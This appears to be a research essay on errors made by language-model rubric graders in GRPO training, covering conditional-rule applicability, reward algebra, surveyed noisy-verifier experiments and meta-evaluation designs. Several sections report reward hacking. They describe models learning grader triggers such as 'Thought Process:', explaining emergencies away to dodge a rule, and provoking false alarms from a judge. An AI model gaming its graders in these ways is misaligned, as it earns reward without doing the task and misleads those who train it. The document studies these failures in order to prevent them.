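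The automatic graders could also answer N/A, and did so on 11 to 20 of the 25 conversations. Jev was more likely to answer N/A when more workers had. On eight conversations it instead judged that the system did not recover, and it was wrong each time. No worker had answered N/A on seven of the eight, so those seven look like fulfillment errors, unless some workers who saw no error answered "Yes" instead of N/A.

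The conventions explanation is tentative, as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge. They inferred it from the graders' mistakes and did not test it by changing the criterion texts. The example of the missing fact rests on only three conversations. The explanation also fits the Decider badly, since the Decider was given the same texts as the other graders, yet it agreed with the raters on 16 of the 18 replies with no fact to use and came close to human accuracy on the essays. Nothing its developer has disclosed explains the essay result.

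Literal reading, shared training data and a tendency to avoid top marks could each explain part of the pattern. Jev's maker warns that the model may read scope and negation literally, but the language models repeated its errors even with instructions to pay attention to both. A better test would give the graders the raters' own instructions, which should close much of the gap between them if the raters' conventions are the cause.

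### The reply as a clue

A grader may conclude that a situation is an emergency because the reply urges the user to go to hospital, or that it isn't one because the reply is calm.

A grader that relied only on this clue would mark the urgent reply "met" for both the chest pain in prompt A and the sore muscles in prompt B, and would call the rule not applicable to the calm reply in both cases. Two of these four verdicts would be wrong, because the grader would over-apply the rule to the urgent reply about sore muscles and under-apply it to the calm reply about chest pain. It would also never return "not met", because it would take any reply that breaks the rule as evidence that the rule does not apply.

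Two graders with this habit would agree on all four verdicts, so agreement statistics can entirely miss the errors about relevance it causes. The habit leads to disagreement only when one grader relies on the reply more than another, or when graders see different replies to the same prompt. It would probably be strongest for prompt C, where the user's message gives a grader little other evidence of whether the rule applies.

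One way to test this explanation is to ask the grader whether a rule applies to each prompt, once with the reply shown and once with it hidden. If the two sets of verdicts matched, the explanation would be wrong. A search found no such test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The closest evidence is the *CompliBench* review, where GPT-5 often mistook the agent's faulty behavior for a different step of the workflow. A judge that does this seems to infer which rule applies from the conduct it is supposed to check. But the agent's conduct is also evidence of which step the conversation has reached, so relying on it is not always a mistake.

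In HealthBench, the amount of disagreement among physicians also varies between replies to the same prompt. The replies could be changing physicians' views of whether a criterion applies, but some replies are also harder to grade than others, and met/not-met labels aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

Roy and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model that judges relevance only the criterion and the user's prompt, so the reply can't influence its judgment. But that model couldn't judge whether the error-recovery criterion applies, because that depends on what the system said.

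## What each error does to a reward

GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so a wrong verdict affects training only if it changes that comparison. We therefore need to work out how many more points, on average, a reply gets when it follows the rule than when it doesn't.

### The gain from doing what the rule asks

Let *w* be the weight of the emergency rule, and describe the grader by four rates:

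- *m*, the rate of under-application among emergencies
- *f*, the rate of over-application among all other prompts
- *s*, the share of replies with the required advice that it marks met, once it applies the rule
- *t*, the share of replies without that advice that it marks not met, once it applies the rule

A not-applicable verdict earns some fixed number of points, *a*. In an emergency, the two replies then earn on average:

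- urgent reply: *m·a* + (1 − *m*)·*w·s*
- calm reply: *m·a* + (1 − *m*)·*w*·(1 − *t*)

The first term is the same for both, so it disappears when we subtract:

gain where the rule applies = *w*(1 − *m*)(*s* + *t* − 1)

For sore muscles, a perfect grader would give both replies *a*, and the gain would be zero. A grader that over-applies the rule at rate *f* gives the urgent reply (1 − *f*)·*a* + *f·w·s* and the calm one (1 − *f*)·*a* + *f·w*·(1 − *t*), so that:

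gain where the rule does not apply = *w·f*(*s* + *t* − 1)

The factor *s* + *t* − 1, known as Youden's index or *J*, measures how well the grader distinguishes replies with the advice from replies without it. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that finds the advice more often in replies that lack it than in replies that have it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders in training, gives error rates from which we can calculate *J*. On 500 math problems, a language-model grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, so its *J* was about 0.50. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, for a *J* of about 0.90.

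Under-application and both fulfillment errors weaken a correct incentive, while over-application creates a wrong one. The two gains share the factor *J*, so improving how well a grader reads replies strengthens both incentives.

These formulas rest on three assumptions. First, the grader's errors about whether the rule applies don't depend on the reply, so it mistakes chest pain for heartburn equally often whichever reply it sees. Second, a not-applicable verdict earns both replies the same points. Third, the grader judges replies equally accurately whether it was right or wrong to apply the rule. The two gains are the same whether *a* is full marks (the vacuous pass), zero, or anything between.

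A grader that ignores the "if" and only checks for the advice has *m* = 0 and *f* = 1. Its two gains are equal, so it rewards advising people to go to hospital as much for muscle pain as for a heart attack.

### A rule that applies to one prompt in twenty

Suppose that *f* = 0.2, *m* = 0.1, *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, so that *J* = 0.7. For each point of the rule's weight, the urgent reply gains 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in an emergency and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 elsewhere. The emergency rule has a weight of 5, so the urgent reply gains 3.15 points for chest pain and 0.7 for sore muscles. Per prompt, the right incentive is more than four times as strong as the wrong one.

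But if only 5% of prompts describe an emergency, the gain from urgent advice, weighted by share of prompts, is 0.05 × 0.63 = 0.0315 for emergencies and 0.95 × 0.14 = 0.133 for everything else. About four fifths of the training pressure to recommend emergency care then comes from prompts that don't call for it.

The table shows what happens to the two pulls if a developer fixes one thing about the grader at a time.

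| Change to the grader | Pull where the advice is wanted | Pull where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0315 | 0.133 |
| Never misreads a reply (*s* = *t* = 1) | 0.045 | 0.190 |
| Never under-applies (*m* = 0) | 0.035 | 0.133 |
| Over-applies half as often (*f* = 0.1) | 0.0315 | 0.0665 |
| Never over-applies (*f* = 0) | 0.0315 | 0 |

Only the last two changes improve the balance by much. The wanted pull is larger only if *f* is below *q*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of prompts to which the rule applies. That limit is 4.7% when the rule applies to 5% of prompts, 15% when it applies to one in seven (the rough estimate for AgentIF's conditional rules), and 90% when it applies to half. A 20% over-application rate is therefore tolerable for a rule that usually applies, but it makes the unwanted pull larger for a rule that rarely applies.

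How much the sum of the two gains matters depends on how well the model being trained can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If training mostly makes the model more likely to recommend hospital in general, the gains add up, and the sum is the right quantity to look at. If the model separates chest pain from sore muscles perfectly, each gain affects only its own prompts. Both gains are positive, though, so the model still learns to recommend emergency care in both cases, only faster for chest pain. Another criterion that penalizes needless advice would prevent this.

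### Prohibitions, and a counterweight

If the rule forbids something, the same algebra describes the gain from leaving it out. An example is the rule "If the user describes signs of a medical emergency, the reply does not suggest treating it at home." Under-applying this rule makes the model lax, because a reply that tells someone with chest pain to take a hot bath loses fewer points than it should. Over-applying it makes the model over-cautious, because a reply to someone with sore muscles gains points by leaving out rest and stretching, the advice the user wanted. Over-applying a requirement instead leads to replies with unnecessary content.

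The rubric is more likely to penalize over-caution. With a weight of 5 and the same four rates, leaving out the home advice gains 0.7 points on sore muscles. But such a reply may well fail the 3-point criterion about addressing the symptom. If the grader judges replies equally well on that criterion, failing it lowers the reward by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points on average. No criterion in the example rubric deducts points for an unnecessary trip to hospital.

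A rubric writer can penalize needless urgency by adding a second rule, with weight *w′*: "If the user describes no signs of a medical emergency, the reply does not tell them to seek emergency care." The same grader correctly recognizes 80% of harmless prompts, so on harmless prompts the new rule subtracts an average of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points per unit of weight from a needlessly urgent reply, while the old rule still adds 0.14. The two cancel when *w′* is a quarter of *w*. With *w* = 5 and *w′* = 2, urging emergency care for sore muscles changes from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.42. For chest pain, the grader wrongly applies the second rule 10% of the time, which reduces the gain from 3.15 points to 3.01.

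In general, the counterweight works if *w′*(1 − *f*) is greater than *w·f*. This can be true without a better grader, as long as the current one is right about the condition more often than not or the second rule is heavier. The counterweight makes the rubric longer, and it works only if the writer foresaw the needless behavior.

### Scores divided by the applicable rules

Many scorers drop inapplicable rules from the total. Suppose six equally weighted rules apply to a reply, which meets five of them. A seventh rule doesn't apply. A single wrong verdict then has these effects:

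| The grader's mistake | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| False fail on a met rule | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| False pass on the unmet rule | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Under-application of the unmet rule | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Under-application of a met rule | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Over-application of the seventh rule, marked not met | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Over-application of the seventh rule, marked met | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Wrongly marking the unmet rule not applicable gives the same score as a false pass here only because it was the reply's one failure. If the reply had met three of the six rules, a false pass on one of the others would give 4/6, or 0.67, and a not-applicable verdict would give 3/5, or 0.60. The effect of an applicability error on the score therefore depends on how the reply did on the other rules.

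One over-application lowers this reply's score less than one false fail, but over-applications have more chances to happen. If only one conditional rule in seven applies, six applicable rules come with 36 inapplicable ones, and a grader with *f* = 0.2 wrongly applies about seven of those. A reply usually lacks content it didn't need, so with *t* = 0.8 the grader fails it on about six of the seven. The score falls from 0.83 to 6/13, or 0.46, even though the grader judged all six applicable rules correctly.

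The gains derived above remain after the division, but the rule's weight *w* is replaced by its share of the total, *w*/(*n* + *w*), where *n* is the total points for the other rules. In the emergency rubric that share is a half, so the urgent reply gains 0.315 on chest pain and 0.07 on sore muscles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Dividing by the number of applicable rules also adds noise when the grader is inconsistent about which rules apply. Two equally good replies to the same prompt can score 0.83 and 0.71 because the grader applied the seventh rule to one and not the other. In a group of two, GRPO turns any difference in score, however small, into one positive and one negative advantage of the same fixed size.

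### Errors that depend on the reply

The assumption most likely to fail is that applicability errors have nothing to do with the reply, since a calm reply that explains chest pain as muscular can talk the grader out of the emergency rule. So let *m₁* be the rate of under-application for the urgent reply and *m₀* the rate for the calm one. If a not-applicable verdict earns full marks, the gain in an emergency becomes:

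gain = *w*[(*s* + *t* − 1) + *m₁*(1 − *s*) − *m₀t*]

With both rates at 0.1, the gain is 0.63*w*, as before. If the reassuring explanation works on the grader half the time (*m₀* = 0.5), the gain drops to 0.31*w*. The gain reaches zero when *m₀* is about 0.89, and above that the model gets a higher reward in a real emergency by explaining the symptoms away.

That threshold is high because recommending emergency care is easy. If the rule instead required a difficult dosage calculation that the model gets right 30% of the time, an honest attempt would earn about 0.47*w* on average with the same grader. Skipping the calculation and persuading the grader half the time that the rule doesn't apply would earn 0.60*w*. The harder the requirement, the less often the model has to persuade the grader for skipping it to earn more than an honest attempt.

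In the extreme case, the grader decides whether the rule applies from the reply alone. The urgent reply then earns 0.9*w* for either prompt, and the calm reply earns whatever a not-applicable verdict is worth. If that is full marks, calm replies score slightly higher for both prompts, even for chest pain. If it is zero, urgent replies score far higher for both, even for sore muscles. No choice of *a* helps, since the reward does not depend on the patient's symptoms.

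### Training with random errors

Experiments can test whether incentives of this size change a model's behavior. Most have used math and code tasks, where a single check decides whether an answer is right and researchers can add errors at a known rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat GRPO training as a competition between good and bad replies to a prompt. If *p* is the share of bad replies, their equation for how it changes is:

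rate of change of *p* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether bad replies become more or less common. If *J* is positive, training eliminates bad replies. If it is zero, training favors neither good nor bad replies, and if it is negative, bad replies become dominant. Grading errors that leave *J* positive change how long training takes but not where it ends, which is what "rate, not fate" in the title means. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy on new problems rose for positive *J* and fell for negative *J*, as the equation predicts.

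This result is reassuring for fulfillment errors and under-application. In the worked example, the effective *J* for chest pain is 0.63 instead of 1, so the model should still learn to recommend emergency care, only later. For over-application, the same result is worrying. For sore muscles, the calm reply is better but the grader rewards the urgent one more, so the effective *J* is −0.14. Although this value is small, under the equation the model eventually sends everyone with sore muscles to hospital, given enough training and no opposing pressure. A lower *f* only delays this.

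GRPO's division by σ makes the balance between emergencies and harmless prompts worse if the grader errs separately on each reply. Suppose half the replies in each group are urgent, the replies differ only on the emergency rule, and a rule marked not applicable earns full marks. Most replies to harmless prompts then get full marks, so rewards vary much less there, and dividing by the smaller σ enlarges the gap between urgent and other replies. An urgent reply gains 1.28 in emergencies and 0.49 elsewhere, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. If the grader instead judges whether the rule applies once per prompt, and treats one harmless prompt in five as an emergency for every reply, the ratio returns to 4.5 to 1.

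The equation describes an idealized case. In practice, developers stop training after a fixed number of steps, and many add a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from the original. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with this penalty settles at an intermediate point that depends on *J*. Under those conditions, a weak wrong incentive would produce slightly too much hospital advice, but that advice would not take over the model's responses.

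Experiments broadly indicate that training tolerates random errors, within limits. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the best reward that a code-writing model reached at different rates of false fails and false passes. It was 0.892 with both at 5%, 0.891 with 40% false fails and 5% false passes, 0.887 with 5% false fails and 40% false passes, and 0.851 with both at 40%. With both at 50%, where a verdict carries no information, it was 0.781. Nearly all the runs used a single random seed, and the best reward overstates how well a noisy run did. According to the paper, the differences don't show which error is worse. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, false passes did lower accuracy slightly more. At *J* = 0.3, accuracy was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, against 20.8 with a clean reward.

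The tolerance also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which one model's score on a math test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In rubric experiments covered by the same review, training on incomplete rubrics reduced scores gradually, while training on negated rubrics cut them from 23.4 to 2.9. A missing rule creates no incentive, like a rule with *m* = 1, whereas a negated rule rewards violations of the original rule.

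Applicability errors are usually not random. A grader that mistakes muscle pain for an emergency will probably do so for most users who report it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on code, where most studies inject random errors although real test suites make persistent errors on particular tasks. In Gupta and Joshi's review, the closest parallel to over-application is a study that built wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes, so that training rewarded the same wrong answer each time a question came up. Accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. That loss is mild, but a wrong answer to one math problem doesn't transfer to the next, whereas a habit of recommending the hospital when in doubt could spread to every health question.

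Some researchers correct the training update for the grader's known error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does this for reward models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates how often a rule-based checker rejects right answers by having a small language model recheck the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this method gains 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected checker. On the wrong answer keys, the correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rate.

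The formulas suggest that such a correction would not help with over-application either. If it restored the full difference between met and unmet replies, it would act like a grader with *J* = 1, which gives 0.045 where the advice is wanted and 0.190 where it isn't (second row of the earlier table). Removing the wrong incentive would require identifying which prompts are emergencies, and a grader that could do that would not need the correction.

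### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

When a grader's errors depend on the wording of the reply, their average rate is no longer a good guide to their effect on training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests this on arithmetic tasks with a grader that passes wrong answers containing a certain feature. As Gupta and Joshi summarize the results, a grader that always passed replies with the word "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, because writing the word was easier than doing the sum. When the grader instead passed replies that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

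When the trigger "python" worked only 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the trigger, and training was nearly normal. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a reassuring explanation of chest pain raises the expected reward only if it sways the grader almost every time. They also fit the exception, since the model could learn to do the arithmetic tasks honestly, and a dodge that works half the time is more attractive when honest attempts usually fail.

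Models find such triggers without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that could be fooled by the opening phrases of reasoning texts. After training against it, 94.26% of outputs read "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to empty replies. It is enough that some replies contain the trigger by chance, and the model need not intend to deceive.

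Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, put the general point in one sentence: in training, "any systematic rubric mis-execution becomes an incentive for the policy", the policy being the model in training. They also show why an ordinary accuracy figure can miss the problem. Their grader checks replies to questions about images. For criteria with a definite answer, it extracts the answer from the reply, and a program compares it with the correct one. The team tested it on ordinary replies and on replies built to deserve no credit:

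| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Wrongly credited: no final answer | Wrongly credited: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Also sees the correct answers | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Judges everything itself, without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The last version is the most accurate on ordinary replies but among the worst on the replies that a model in training would drift toward. The grader that also sees the image seems to work out the answer itself and then grade the reply as if it had given that answer. This resembles judging an emergency from the reply, since in both cases the grader uses one source of information in place of another.

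Most of the replies in that test were false passes, because they failed the requirement and the grader credited them anyway. Fan and Yoon use "vacuous credit" for a similar error, in which a grader still gives credit after someone removes the evidence that a criterion requires. Despite its name, vacuous credit is a false pass and doesn't involve rules that don't apply. The experiments on triggers also concern fulfillment. They don't directly show that a model in training would learn to persuade a grader that a rule doesn't apply, but this seems a safe inference because a point gained through a wrong "not applicable" counts the same as any other in GRPO.

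### A judge that flagged three cases in four

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closer to conditional rules in *PROBE*. They built a simulated airline assistant with 20 policies and, keeping the assistant fixed, trained a second, smaller model to play a customer and provoke violations. The customer model's reward depended mainly on how many different policies the assistant broke and how serious the violations were. Programs checked 16 of the policies, and a language-model judge checked the other four.

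After training, two of the paper's authors labeled 208 of the judge's cases by hand as violation or no violation, and agreed on 207. The table compares their labels with the judge's verdicts on those 207 cases.

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 159 cases (77%), and the humans flagged 42. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.084. The judge caught 90% of the violations (*t*) but cleared only 27% of the cases without one (*s*), so *J* is about 0.17. The judge had looked fine beforehand because, over repeated calls, it gave the same conversation the same label more than 90% of the time.

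Mishra and colleagues don't say how many of the 121 false alarms concerned rules that had not come into play. With only two labels, "no violation" covers both obeyed and inapplicable rules. The results for each policy give some indication:

| Policy | Condition | Share of flags that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mention premium options | When they are available | 65% |
| Suggest a round trip | When a return is plausible | 12% |
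| Never reveal internal pricing codes | None | 18% |
| Get explicit confirmation first | Before any change to a booking | 0% |

The pricing rule always applies, yet the judge was wrong about it more than four times in five, so misreading the assistant's replies must account for part of the 121. The confirmation rule, by contrast, applies only when the assistant is about to hold, book, change or cancel a flight, which this assistant almost never did. In 50 test conversations with a customer model trained by GRPO, it made 461 searches, 6 holds and 3 bookings. During that customer model's training, the judge's flags on the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, and a program that looks for booking changes without confirmation confirmed none of them. Unless the counted conversations were very different from the tested ones, nearly all of these flags were over-applications, on turns where there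 was nothing to confirm.

The rise in flags is more worrying. The confirmation rule carried the highest severity, 4 points against 0.5 for the premium and round-trip rules, so a false alarm on it was worth eight times as much. GRPO made the customer model better at producing conversations that triggered false alarms. The flags did not escalate with DPO, a training method that learns only from the best and the worst reply in each group. Under GRPO, a model learned to trigger an applicability error, which the injected-error experiments could only suggest might happen.

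The false alarms did limited damage because the reward gave full credit for the first violation of a policy in a conversation, half for the second and none after that, so repeated false alarms soon stopped adding to it. When Mishra and colleagues rescored everything with programs alone, the best customer models' coverage fell from 60% to 55% of the 20 policies because the confirmation rule dropped out, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

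The case also differs from the emergency rule in who receives the reward. The customer model gained from false alarms, and the assistant accused of breaking the rules was not in training. An assistant trained on the same verdicts would lose points on turns where it only searched for flights. It might start asking for confirmation before every search, or find a phrase that stops the judge from reporting a violation. For this rule, a developer can simply have a program check whether the assistant called a booking tool, since *m* and *f* don't arise for a condition that a program can check.

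### Advice that nobody needed

The prediction that over-application leads to needless advice holds only if nothing else in the rubric penalizes that advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested that condition directly for medical rubrics by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the rubric reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a high-risk test that the patient didn't need changed it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.

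A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still not penalize a needless test, because no criterion mentions it. No penalty would then offset any gain from over-application, even the 0.14 in the worked example.

After training on summed criteria, with nothing to offset gains in reward, a small model scored higher on detailed rubrics (32.1, up from 26.6). But its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the reply clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever," it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

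The paper attributes the extra advice to adding up separate criteria, which lets a reply make up for a missed decision with easy extras. The evidence for this is good. Counting a group of criteria only when a reply met all of them raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, with the wording of the criteria unchanged. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. The result is therefore not evidence that over-application caused the extra advice.

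Errors by the training judge could still have contributed, since most of the comparisons changed how the reward was calculated but kept the same judge. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the untrained model's answer and a stronger outside judge did not. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria. The increase would be expected if the answers had drifted toward what that family of judges over-credits, but the outside judge is also a language model and may be stricter about long answers.

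The paper's remedy adds a "failure clause" to each group of criteria, a sentence naming something that voids the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the penalty for the needless high-risk test from zero to 5.8 points. Like the second emergency rule above, the clause lets the grader penalize an unwanted behavior only if someone has written that behavior down beforehand. With these clauses, the physicians' score reached 36.8, still well below the model's 54.1 before any training.

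## Test designs that measure the two errors separately

The error rates in the reward calculations were invented. To measure a grader's real error rates, a developer needs a meta-evaluation, which tests the grader against reference labels. Those labels have to record separately whether the rule's condition applied and whether its requirement was met. If the reference label for the calm reply to sore muscles is only "met", a grader can match it without having understood the user's message.

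### Labeling the condition and the requirement

For the emergency rule, a tester could proceed in four steps:

1. Raters read each user's message with the reply hidden and record whether it describes signs of an emergency.
2. Raters read the reply and record whether it tells the user to seek emergency care now, whatever the message said.
3. The tester combines the two answers into one reference label: not applicable, met or not met.
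4. The grader judges the same items with the same three verdicts, and the tester counts how often each verdict goes with each label.

Hiding the reply in step 1 keeps a reassuring explanation from swaying the raters as it might sway the grader. Step 2 covers every item, including the sore muscles, so the tester can later change the definition of an emergency without relabeling the replies. Covering every item works only if the requirement makes sense without the condition. Raters can see in any conversation whether a reply urges emergency care, but they can't judge the length of a commit summary when there is no commit.

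This design assigns each wrong verdict to one cell of the three-by-three table, but it doesn't show how the grader reached a correct verdict. A grader that infers the emergency from the reply's urgent tone will correctly mark the urgent reply to chest pain "met", which counts as a success in the table. The first step also fails for conditions that depend on the reply, since raters can't settle those from the prompt.

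Dang and colleagues split each checker for their 823 contributor rules into two parts. The precondition finds whatever the rule covers in an agent's work, such as every commit it made or every file it changed, and the post-condition checks whether each of those things meets the rule. If the precondition finds nothing, the checker returns "inapplicable", which doesn't count as a pass. For example, under a 71-character limit on commit summaries, a 41-character summary satisfies the rule, a 93-character one violates it, and the rule is inapplicable to a contribution without a commit.

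The checkers come with 2,603 test cases, and 767 of the 823 checkers have cases for all three outcomes. Nine of the others can't, because they look only for something forbidden. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, has its own command for running tests, and one of its rules forbids contributors from calling the general-purpose tool directly. When a contribution obeys this rule, the checker finds nothing to examine, so it marks the rule as inapplicable and never as met. This is the same wording problem as in the three versions of the emergency rule, but in code.

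Two software engineers then reviewed 150 of the checkers independently, and they answered separate questions about the two parts:

| Question about the checker | Raw agreement | Kappa | Checkers in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it encode the rule as written? | 99.3% | 0.89 | 1 |
| Does the precondition select the right things? | 96.0% | 0.73 | 6 |
| Does the post-condition judge them correctly? | 98.0% | 0.72 | 3 |

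All six disputes about preconditions were over whether the precondition selected more than the rule covers, which would be over-application written into a program. The separate questions revealed this, whereas a single accept-or-reject verdict would have shown only that the engineers accepted about 87% of the checkers. The difference between six disputes and three is too small to show that preconditions are harder to review, and the kappas are almost the same.

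Programs can therefore make applicability errors too, unless they test the condition itself. Dang and colleagues class 529 of their 823 checkers as approximate, meaning that they look for a visible trace of what the rule is about. One scikit-learn rule covers estimators, the library's name for models that learn from data. Its checker treats any new class with a "fit" method as an estimator, so it over-applies the rule to other classes that have one. The checker for a matplotlib rule about code copied from elsewhere looks in only one folder, so it under-applies the rule by missing copied code in other places.

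Dang and colleagues decided against a language-model grader because it might score the same work differently on a second run, and because one model's judgement would decide whether another had complied. Their checkers could still supply reference labels for testing a model grader. But if a checker's precondition includes cases where the rule doesn't apply, a grader that correctly answers "not applicable" will seem to under-apply the rule.

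### A judge with an "n/a" verdict

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the memory of AI assistants, uses a language-model judge whose possible verdicts are "applied", "violated" and "n/a". In one scenario, a user mentions in passing that every public endpoint (an address where outside programs can send requests) must have rate limiting, a cap on how often anyone can use it. In a later session, the user asks for a new endpoint for forgotten passwords without mentioning the rule. The reply passes only if it includes rate limiting.

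The pass rate is the number of "applied" verdicts divided by the total number of "applied" and "violated" verdicts. Excluding "n/a" verdicts is right when those verdicts are correct. But in the scenarios that plant a single rule, the final request is always a task that the rule covers, so every "n/a" there is an under-application by the judge, unless the scenario itself is faulty.

Suppose a system follows the rule in 12 of 20 scenarios and violates it in 8, for a true pass rate of 60%. If the judge marks three of the violations "n/a", the pass rate becomes 12 out of 17, or 71%. The error can't be seen in the pass rate alone, but it is clear from the count of "n/a" verdicts, which should be zero because the rule applies in every scenario. Scenarios of this kind therefore give an under-application rate with almost no extra work, as long as someone publishes the count. They can't measure over-application,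 because they would not detect a judge that treats every rule as applicable.

### Physicians' labels for emergencies

Something close to step 1 already exists for the emergency rule. Physicians sorted HealthBench's 482 conversations about when to refer someone to emergency care into emergencies, non-emergencies and "conditionally emergent" cases, where the answer depends on facts the user hasn't given. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a majority of physicians chose the same category for 453 of the 482: 139 emergencies, 180 conditional cases and 134 non-emergencies.

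They then gave five models each conversation, without the rubric or the physicians' category, and asked for the right category. The models answered only the question that a grader has to settle before applying the emergency rule, and did not grade any replies.

| Model | Non-emergencies classed as emergencies | Conditional cases recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0 of 134 | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0 of 134 | 70.0% |
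| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 134 | 78.9% |
| GPT Sol | 3 of 134 | 76.1% |
| GPT Luna | 6 of 134 | 61.7% |

The models almost never mistook a non-emergency for an emergency, but they missed between 14% and 38% of the conditional cases. All five also misjudged some clear cases. Their macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the three categories, with 1 being perfect, were between 0.70 and 0.81, lower than missed conditional cases alone could produce. Most errors on clear cases probably put the case in the conditional category, since the models so rarely mistook a non-emergency for an emergency.

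Some of the "missed" conditional cases, the middle category, may also reflect a definition narrower than HealthBench's. You et al. told the models that a case is conditional when the assistant should ask about missing risk factors before deciding. HealthBench's definition also allows a reply to set out what to do in each situation ("if the pain spreads to your arm, call an ambulance").

### What discarding disputed items hides

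You et al. left out the 29 conversations (only 6% of the total) on which no single category had a majority. There is no obvious alternative if every item needs one correct answer, but these are the conversations on which physicians couldn't agree whether the rule applies.

Suppose a grader is right about 430 of the 453 labeled conversations, or 95%. Its accuracy over the full set would be 89% if it were wrong about all 29 others and 95% if it were right about all 29. The range is narrow here because the excluded share is small.

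It would be much wider if the tester allowed only yes-or-no labels. The 180 conditional cases fit neither "emergency" nor "not an emergency", so the tester would have to discard them as well. That would bring the total discarded to 209 of the 482 conversations, or 43%, including every one where the answer depends on a missing fact.

Filters can also remove conditional rules before anyone tests a grader. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well assistants keep to instructions over 50 turns, uses rules taken from real conversations. The researchers paired every rule with 100 random tasks and kept it only if each of three language-model judges found that it suited at least 70 of them. "Your answer must include a Python function definition" fails this filter because it makes sense only for programming tasks. A second filter removed rules if the judges agreed less than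 70% of the time on whether a reply had followed them.

Both filters make sense for a benchmark of assistants, which needs rules that apply to nearly every task, but they make the remaining rules almost useless for measuring applicability errors. A remaining rule may still be a poor fit for up to 30% of tasks, and a judge limited to yes and no has to count it as met or unmet on those tasks. RubricEval has a similar limitation because it dropped the criteria on which its models agreed too easily or could not agree at all.

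A tester can put disputed items in a separate group and record each rater's vote, instead of forcing a label or discarding them. That group has no error rate, but the tester can report how often the grader applies the rule to those items and compare that with the share of raters who would. If raters split evenly on the 29 conversations and a grader calls every one an emergency, the developer should know that before using the grader as a source of rewards.

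### Removing the condition from the rule

When a grader can only answer "met" or "not met", misjudging whether a rule applies can produce the same wrong verdict as misjudging whether it was met. Labels show that the verdict is wrong, but not which error caused it. An experiment by Qi and colleagues separates the two causes without asking for a third verdict, although its models were writing replies, not grading them.

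Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed in AgentIF, deleted the condition so that the constraint always applied, left everything else unchanged, and ran the models again. A model that now succeeded must have been able to meet the requirement, so the researchers attributed its original failure to misjudging the condition. A model that failed again had a problem with the requirement. More than 30% of the failures came from misjudging the condition.

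One weakness of the figure is that every failure in the experiment came from a rule that AgentIF counted as active, because the benchmark leaves a constraint out of the score when its condition doesn't hold. The experiment could find models that ignored a rule they should have followed, but not models that followed one they should have ignored.

It also selected failures and retested each one. Suppose a model follows a certain kind of rule 60% of the time for reasons that have nothing to do with conditions. If removing the condition is enough to make the model answer afresh, it will succeed on up to 60% of its earlier failures, and all of those failures will look like errors about the condition. Qi and colleagues set the models to their least random setting, which reduces this effect, but even a small edit to a prompt can change the reply. Testers can control for this by rewording the failed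 rules while keeping their conditions. If 30% of failures disappear after removing the condition and 10% after merely rewording the rule, the condition accounts for only about 20 percentage points.

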